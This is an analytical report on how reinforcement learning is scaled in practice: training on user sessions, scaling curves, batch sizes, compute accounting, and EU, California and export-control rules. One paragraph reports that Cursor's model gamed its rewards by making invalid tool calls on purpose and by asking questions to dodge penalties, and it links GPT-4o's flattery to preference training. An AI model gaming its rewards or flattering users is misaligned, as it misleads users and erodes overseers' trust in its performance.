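The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has achieved. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Public examples cannot settle this because many are small. AsiaOne describes one project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them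 into 10,750 training examples in two languages.

A company that relies on a competitor's fleet also has little control over the data it gets. The American agencies advise developers to detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, to make the data less useful. A developer that distills its own model on its own spare chips avoids this problem and can record the model's complete reasoning.

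### Learning from users

Serving can also produce training data directly when a developer treats users' sessions as rollouts. The user supplies the task, the released model attempts it, and the user's reaction provides the score. This doesn't require idle chips, and it produces the most data when usage is highest.

Cursor has described the most complete system of this kind. It first used the method for Tab, its code-completion feature, where users either accept or reject each suggestion. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reproduction that counts a suggestion as accepted if the user presses the Tab key, and as rejected if the user edits something else or ten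 seconds pass.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar process for Cursor's coding agent:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current model, such as whether they keep its edits.
2. The company collects billions of tokens of these sessions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. The trainer computes an update.
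4. The company tests the new version for regressions and, if it passes, releases it to users.

A cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the next sessions should come from the newest weights, and releasing the model to users takes the place of weight transfer. In a comparison with real users, the new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often than the old version's, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

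User sessions also make noisy rollouts. A user normally asks for one answer, so the trainer lacks the group of attempts at the same task that GRPO compares. People react differently to the same work. Jackson and colleagues report that they need large batches to see progress, which favours companies with many users. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents come to work for hours before anyone looks at the result.

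Cursor's model soon learned to exploit flaws in its rewards. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make one when it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The company caught both problems and changed the rewards. Patel and AJ attribute a more public failure, GPT-4o's excessive flattery, partly to training on users' preferences.

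A simulated task also belongs to the developer, but a session may contain a customer's source code or personal information. In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, to train on personal data. Jackson and colleagues do not discuss consent or explain how a customer can opt out. If customers refuse, their sessions add nothing to training, no matter how many serving chips they use.

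Anthropic describes what can happen without such rules. It says resellers of access to American models often saved users' conversations without their knowledge and sold them to laboratories for training. It also says that Moonshot secretly sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed them Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges to train its models. Some requests contained live passwords and internal company code. These are a competitor's accusations, but Anthropic could see the requests because they arrived on its servers.

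## What extra rollouts buy in capability

Rollouts from borrowed chips are worthwhile only if they make the model noticeably better. Researchers measure this with a learning curve, which plots a test score against the compute used for reinforcement learning. On most published curves, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points. A 40% increase then adds about a seventh as much as a tenfold one, because the base-10 logarithm of 1.4 is 0.146. The size of the gain depends on how steep the curve is and on whether the extra chips allow more updates or only more rollouts per update.

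### Ord's estimate and Epoch AI's reply

Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on the AIME mathematics competition over a roughly hundredfold increase in compute. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times more compute. OpenAI's chart for o3, on another version of AIME, fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

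Ord concludes that ten times more reinforcement learning is worth about as much as letting the model think three times longer. His comparison with pretraining is more speculative. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last, and he estimates that reinforcement learning would need a millionfold increase to produce the same gain as one such step.

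The early gains from reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because developers started from a very small base. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the total rises by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord judged in October 2025 that xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 and that other leading developers were close. Idle serving chips reduce the cost of a small increase, but they cannot supply enough compute for a tenfold one.

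Epoch AI replied in February 2026, agreeing that longer thinking is often the more efficient way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve. But OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, so Ord was reading slopes from a few points on an unlabelled scale. Better training methods can also make the curve steeper. Epoch AI pointed to a recipe whose scores rose more than twice as steeply as those of plain GRPO, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. It added that developers had put much of their effort into new kinds of task, and those gains would not appear on an AIME curve.

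### Curves with numbers on the axes

That recipe is ScaleRL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, developed it in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights. They measured the share of 1,000 unseen mathematics problems that the model solved, and fitted this curve:

score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)ᴮ)

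The midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how sharply the score rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling was 61%, with a margin of about 2 points between repeated runs.

The ceiling depends on the method and model as well as compute. In an earlier version of the recipe, computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-weight model using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

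Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows success on training tasks rising in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training steps, while accuracy on unseen tasks also grows smoothly. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports similar straight-line gains on mathematics and coding tests over thousands of steps, and a final score of 97.0% on AIME 2025, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress on that test.

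Microsoft raised the maximum length of a rollout from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens during training, so later steps used more compute. Its later gains would look smaller if plotted against compute instead of steps.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play chess to study how pretraining affects the curve. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added a fixed number of points, which was larger for models with more pretraining. As the compute budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. A language model with a billion weights, trained on mathematics text, also learned faster after more pretraining. Extra rollouts therefore help a developer most when it already has a strong base model.

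Extrapolating these curves is risky. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The forecasts held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. When the training data included some coding problems, the gains levelled off earlier than a straight line predicted. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found no single straight-line law in the game Craftax and argued against expecting scaling laws in every environment.

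### More rollouts per update or more updates

The number of rollouts in a training run is

problems per update × rollouts per problem × number of updates.

Borrowed chips can raise the first two numbers by running more rollouts in parallel. They do less to increase the number of updates, because each rollout still has to produce its tokens in order. Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI hardware, has argued that slow rollouts on older chips lead to larger batches, and that fewer training steps then fit into a few months.

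Slow rollouts limit training most when it is synchronous. At 20 tokens per second, a rollout of 128,000 tokens takes 107 minutes. If every update had to wait for one, only about 1,200 updates would fit into 90 days. But Microsoft AI trained asynchronously and accepted rollouts up to 40 updates old, which would raise the limit to about 48,000. Slow rollouts still caused problems, because the longest ones, usually on the hardest problems, were also the stalest, and Microsoft lowered the learning rate to keep training stable.

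Larger batches can also make up for having fewer updates. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights on mathematics, using eight rollouts per problem and between 64 and 4,096 problems per update. They raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. With batches of up to 1,024 problems, or 8,192 rollouts, the model learned about equally well from the same total number of rollouts. For a total of 160,000 rollouts, 20 updates of 8,192 rollouts did about as much as 312 updates of 512. Nesov's limit therefore did little harm within this range.

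The learning rate has to change with the batch. When the team doubled the batch from 128 to 256 problems and kept the learning rate the same, the model needed 67% more rollouts to reach the same score.

At 2,048 problems per update, the larger batches stopped paying for themselves. A formula from 2018 by Sam McCandlish and others describes the transition:

updates needed = minimum updates × (1 + critical batch ÷ batch)

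Doubling the batch nearly halves the number of updates needed when the batch is far below the critical size, but a larger batch changes almost nothing when it is already far above that size. The critical size depends on the model and the tasks, so the Tencent team's threshold is not universal. Their training set had only 4,853 problems, and a batch of 4,096 covered most of it at every update, which may have contributed to the poor result. Microsoft's batches held up to 12,000 rollouts, between the largest size that worked for the Tencent team and the smallest that did not. A developer already training at that scale may gain little from larger batches.

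The extra rollouts could instead go to the same problems. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, tested this on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights, using about 120,000 GPU-hours. Models trained with few rollouts per problem improved quickly and then levelled off, while those trained with more kept improving for longer. The best number of rollouts therefore grew with the compute budget, but only up to about 512 per problem, and 2,048 did no better. Larger groups made the models more reliable on easy problems and, on hard ones, helped them find solutions they rarely produced. Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between 8 and 32 rollouts per problem when the total batch size was fixed, so the choice matters mainly when batches are large.

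Generating more rollouts can also leave too little compute for learning from them. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divided fixed budgets between rollouts, updates and scoring for models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Runs that put too much compute into rollouts learned too little from them, while runs that put too much into updates explored too little. For a 3-billion-weight model with simple rule-based scoring, the best runs often used about 72% of their operations for updates. The experiments were small, with only two rollouts per problem.

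### The supply of useful tasks

Extra rollouts add nothing to a GRPO update when the model always or never solves the problem, and more problems become too easy as training goes on. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time, and this raised the ceiling of the learning curve.

Microsoft filters problems in two stages. It first samples 16 rollouts and keeps the problem only if between 5% and 80% succeed. It then completes a group of 128 rollouts and trains on it only if the success rate is between 10% and 80%. A problem that the model never solves thus uses 16 rollouts instead of 128. But the filter also removes nearly all problems that the model solves 5% of the time, because they produce about 6 successes in 128 attempts and the second stage requires at least 13.

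Finding problems in the useful range takes a large supply. For its software tasks, Microsoft began with 102 million proposed code changes from GitHub:

| Stage | Tasks remaining |
|---|---|
| Suitable changes linked to a reported issue | 4.87 million |
| A working environment could be built | 2.08 million |
| Tests distinguished the fix from the faulty code | 745,452 |
| The environment and scoring passed a final check | 265,617 |

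Language models did much of this work. One agent built the environments, and another rewrote vague task descriptions. For science and mathematics, models of four different strengths tried each problem several times to measure its difficulty. Idle serving chips could run all of these models and so turn raw material into tasks, although the developer would still need the raw material and the sandboxes. The sceptics are therefore only partly right that idle GPUs do not supply good tasks.

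The variety of tasks and environments seems to matter as much as the number of rollouts. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it naive to spend nearly the whole budget on rollouts of a few tasks, though its experiments used small models. When Meta increased its training compute for coding tasks in Muse Spark 1.2, it also made the environments more diverse, according to an announcement quoted in Willison's *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (2026).

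Mathematics is the easiest kind of task to run on borrowed chips, but its benefits may stay within mathematics. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports negligible improvement on other subjects after mathematics training. The Berkeley team of Cheng and Huang found that mathematics training raised one model's success on a planning task from 3.8% to 9.9%. On many mathematics tests, however, the trained model solved fewer problems than the original when each had 1,024 attempts. Training had made the model more dependable but narrowed the range of problems it could solve at all.

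### What 40% more generation would add

Suppose harvested chips raise rollout generation by 40%, the new rollouts are as good as the old ones, and the trainer can use them all. The trainer in Chen and colleagues' Qwen3-235B run could have used 41% more rollouts.

On Ord's reading of the o1 chart, a hundredfold increase adds 33 points, so a tenfold one adds 16.5. The gain is then

16.5 × 0.146 ≈ 2.4 points on AIME.

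By Ord's rule, the developer could get the same improvement by letting the model think 18% longer. Epoch AI does not estimate a slope, but its example suggests that a better recipe could double Ord's, for a gain of 4.8 points.

Both figures assume that the trainer turns the new rollouts into 40% more updates. If it makes larger batches instead, McCandlish's formula gives a smaller effective increase:

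| Use of the extra rollouts | Effective increase in compute | Gain on Ord's slope | Gain on twice that slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% more updates | 40% | 2.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 40% larger batches, from a quarter of the critical size | 30% | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 40% larger batches, from the critical size | 17% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 40% larger batches, from four times the critical size | 6% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

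The size of the batch thus matters as much as the choice between Ord and Epoch AI.

The ScaleRL curve, by contrast, levels off towards a ceiling. The next table uses its ceiling of 61% and a B of 2.01, the value from the team's 16,000-hour comparison runs. It assumes a starting score of 21%, which leaves 40 points to gain.

| Compute before the extra chips | Share of possible gain, before | Share of possible gain, after | Points added |
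|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of the midpoint | 10% | 18% | 3.1 |
| At the midpoint | 50% | 66% | 6.5 |
| 3 times the midpoint | 90% | 95% | 1.8 |
| 10 times the midpoint | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.2 |

These points are on a different test from Ord's, so only their rough size is comparable. The same 40% is worth over 30 times more in the middle of the curve than near its end. Late in a run, a developer would do better to use the chips to run harder tasks, or to build them, than to generate more rollouts of the old ones.

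A gain of 2 points is also no larger than the margin between repeated ScaleRL runs, while switching to 32-bit precision added 9 points. If a developer's reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold a year, 40% more compute equals about 53 days of growth, whatever the slope. If rivals grow as fast, the developer's lead stays at about 53 days for as long as it keeps borrowing chips.

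## How training compute is counted when serving chips contribute

Suppose a developer generates 40% more rollouts by borrowing chips that serve users during the day. Accountants, outside researchers and regulators would each count the extra compute differently, and some could miss it.

### One chip in the company's accounts

A company that sells access to a model splits its computing costs mainly between cost of revenue, which covers delivering what customers bought, and research and development, which covers making new models. The split affects gross margin, the share of revenue left after cost of revenue, which investors use to judge whether serving a model is profitable. It doesn't affect total profit, because both categories are deducted in the same quarter.

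A hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour serves users for 14 hours a day, generates rollouts for 8 and spends 2 switching between the two.

| How the developer divides the cost | Cost of revenue | Research |
|---|---|---|
| All to serving, because it bought the chip for users | $48 | $0 |
| By hours, with the changeover charged to research | $28 | $20 |

Charging the chip's whole cost to serving matches Patel and AJ's description of the spare computation as effectively free. Dividing the cost by hours assigns 42% of it to research, although the developer spends the same amount either way.

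Anthropic's registration statement shows how much the choice of counting method could matter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total compute bill for the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) puts cost of revenue at $2.4 billion, which implies a gross margin of 85%. If all of that cost was compute, about $6.5 billion of the compute bill went to other uses, mainly research. Kahn also describes $9.7 billion as computing costs for research, but that exceeds the whole compute bill, so it must include other expenses, such as researchers' pay.

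The reported figures are consistent with either way of dividing a shared chip's cost between serving and research. Suppose research used 18% of the serving fleet's time, the share that was free at DeepSeek. If Anthropic charged those hours to serving, charging them to research instead would cut cost of revenue to $2.0 billion and raise the margin to 88%. If it had already charged them to research, the full serving fleet cost $2.9 billion, and counting all of it would lower the margin to 82%. The accounting choice could change the margin by about three points in either direction.

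Total compute spending per dollar of revenue avoids the problem because it includes every chip. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that this ratio fell from $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025 to $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026. Based on the figures in Sacra's *Anthropic*, it rose to $0.58 in the third quarter. Sacra warns that the ratio does not establish a gross margin, because the spending covers more than serving customers.

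Suppliers' bills would not settle the split between training and serving either. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, report that OpenAI paid Microsoft close to half of its $34 billion in costs for 2025, including about 81% of its cost of revenue. A bill for rented chips shows how many hours the customer had them, but not necessarily whether the customer used them to serve users or generate rollouts.

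### Estimates from outside

Epoch AI divides developers' compute spending into research and other uses, relying on press reports for Anthropic. For 2025, it counted the reported $4.1 billion spent on training models as research compute. It estimated that inference cost $2.7 billion, based on revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%.

The total of $6.8 billion agrees well with the later filing. Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter. That falls between the $2.0 billion spent in the previous quarter and the roughly $3.4 billion spent in the next. The split between research and inference is less certain. If Anthropic had used 18% of the compute counted as inference for research, research compute would have been about $4.6 billion, 12% more than Epoch AI's figure.

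Estimates for a single model usually start from the training cluster. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the standard formula:

training compute = number of chips × time in use × peak speed × utilization.

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that the run achieves. For one model in the guidelines, 370,000 hours on H100 chips at a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilization give about 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

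An outsider who estimates training compute from the cluster's size and the run's length will miss any rollouts generated at another site. Suppose 10,000 H100s train for 90 days at 25% utilization, performing 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Another 5,000 H100s, normally used for serving, generate rollouts for eight hours each night at 12.5% utilization. They add 17% to the run's chip-hours but only 8% to its operations, so an estimate of operations based on the cluster alone would be fairly close.

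An outsider's underestimate of training compute grows when a serving fleet also generates much of the training text. An outsider can also overestimate the number of operations by assuming pretraining's utilization for the whole run, because reinforcement learning inside the cluster uses chips less fully than pretraining does.

### What the law counts

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes in the count activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

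The European Commission interpreted training compute broadly in its guidelines. Providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". If a developer trains on synthetic data that is not public, it must count the forward passes that produced the data, including those for data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100.

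The annex on training compute does not mention reinforcement learning, but rollouts fit the description of unpublished synthetic data, so a developer should presumably count them. This includes rollouts that contribute nothing to the update because every rollout in their group succeeded or every one failed. The location of the chips does not affect the count. Neither does the number format, because the Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one.

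California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes the first training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications". Unlike the EU recital, the law's definition mentions reinforcement learning, but it does not mention synthetic data.

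| Work on the serving fleet | EU, 10²⁵ threshold | California, 10²⁶ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Count, if they are unpublished synthetic data | Probably count as reinforcement learning |
| Text written by a finished teacher model | Counts unless the text is public | Not named |
| Training the teacher | Does not count | Not named |
| Evaluating a new model | Does not count | Not named |

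Because evaluations are exempt, a developer could run them on its serving fleet at night and free chips for training, and the evaluations would add nothing to the EU total. User sessions that become training data, as at Cursor, are harder to classify, because the model generated them to answer customers and would have done so even if they were never used for training. The Commission's annex has no specific rule for such sessions.

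The count also depends on the estimation method. For some large models that use all their weights for every token, the European Commission lets providers estimate operations as 6 × weights × training tokens. This formula covers the trainer's forward and backward passes but not the rollouts. A developer that generated 2.5 tokens for each one it trained on would leave out about 45% of the operations in reinforcement learning if it used only this formula, so it would have to count the generator's passes separately.

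The Commission accepts estimates of training compute within a 30% margin of error. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also adjust the threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers there removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covers. The state's technology department instead recommends changes to the legislature each year.

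### A model that crosses the threshold through generated data

A hypothetical model uses 100 billion weights for each token. Its developer pretrains it on 12 trillion tokens, including 1.2 trillion written by a larger teacher model. The teacher uses 500 billion weights per token and wrote 2.4 trillion tokens in total, half of which the developer discarded.

| Work | Tokens | Operations per token | Total operations |
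|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 12 trillion | 6 × 10¹¹ | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning updates | 1 trillion | 6 × 10¹¹ | 0.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Rollouts | 2.5 trillion | 2 × 10¹¹ | 0.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Teacher's text | 2.4 trillion | 10¹² | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| **Total** | | | **10.7 × 10²⁴** |

The training cluster performs 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold. Rollouts raise the total to 8.3 × 10²⁴, and the teacher's text raises it to 1.07 × 10²⁵. The model exceeds the threshold only because the developer must count the compute used to generate data. If the developer published the teacher's text, the Commission's exemption would reduce the total to 8.3 × 10²⁴, although the model would be the same.

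All the generation could run on serving chips, but it would take about 9,000 H100s for eight hours a night over 90 nights at 12.5% utilization. A small company would not have that much spare capacity. The total is only 7% above the threshold, so two estimates made in good faith and within the 30% margin could fall on opposite sides of it.

If every quantity were ten times larger, the model would reach 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations with its rollouts and 1.07 × 10²⁶ with the teacher's text. Its status in California would then depend on whether synthetic data counts as part of the original training run, which the definition does not specify. This may soon matter in practice, since Anthropic's McCandlish has said most Claude models released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

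### Chip export rules

American export rules set limits on a chip's measurable properties, without separate categories for chips that generate output and chips that compute updates. The choice of property can favour one kind of work over the other.

In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of links between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but cut its fastest links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The rule thus slowed the communication between chips that gradient updates depend on. A year later, the department dropped the link limit and relied on arithmetic speed and arithmetic speed per unit of chip area. Nvidia then sold the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but memory that was a fifth faster. Because memory speed limits decoding,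 the H20 was far better suited to generation than to gradient updates.

The government closed that gap in April 2025 by requiring a licence for the H20, then allowed sales again that summer. In January 2026, the department agreed to consider licences case by case for chips, including Nvidia's H200, that fall below separate limits on arithmetic speed and memory speed.

Supporters of tight controls argue that reinforcement learning makes generation chips a training resource. In July 2025, a group of former officials and policy experts, including the former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, urged the commerce secretary to stop H20 sales, partly because the chip was so good at inference. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that restrictions push Chinese developers towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei and deprive American companies of a large market. Nvidia gains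 from the sales, but restrictions do risk strengthening a competitor.

The evidence on reinforcement learning favours the supporters on one point, since generation chips could take over up to 40% of a run that divides its chip time equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Even a chip that only answers users frees a better one for updates. But the remaining 60% still needs tightly connected chips, so limits on those would continue to slow a Chinese developer with plenty of H20s. Limits on memory speed would slow the rest of the run as well, but they would also restrict ordinary services, because chips that answer users well also generate rollouts well.
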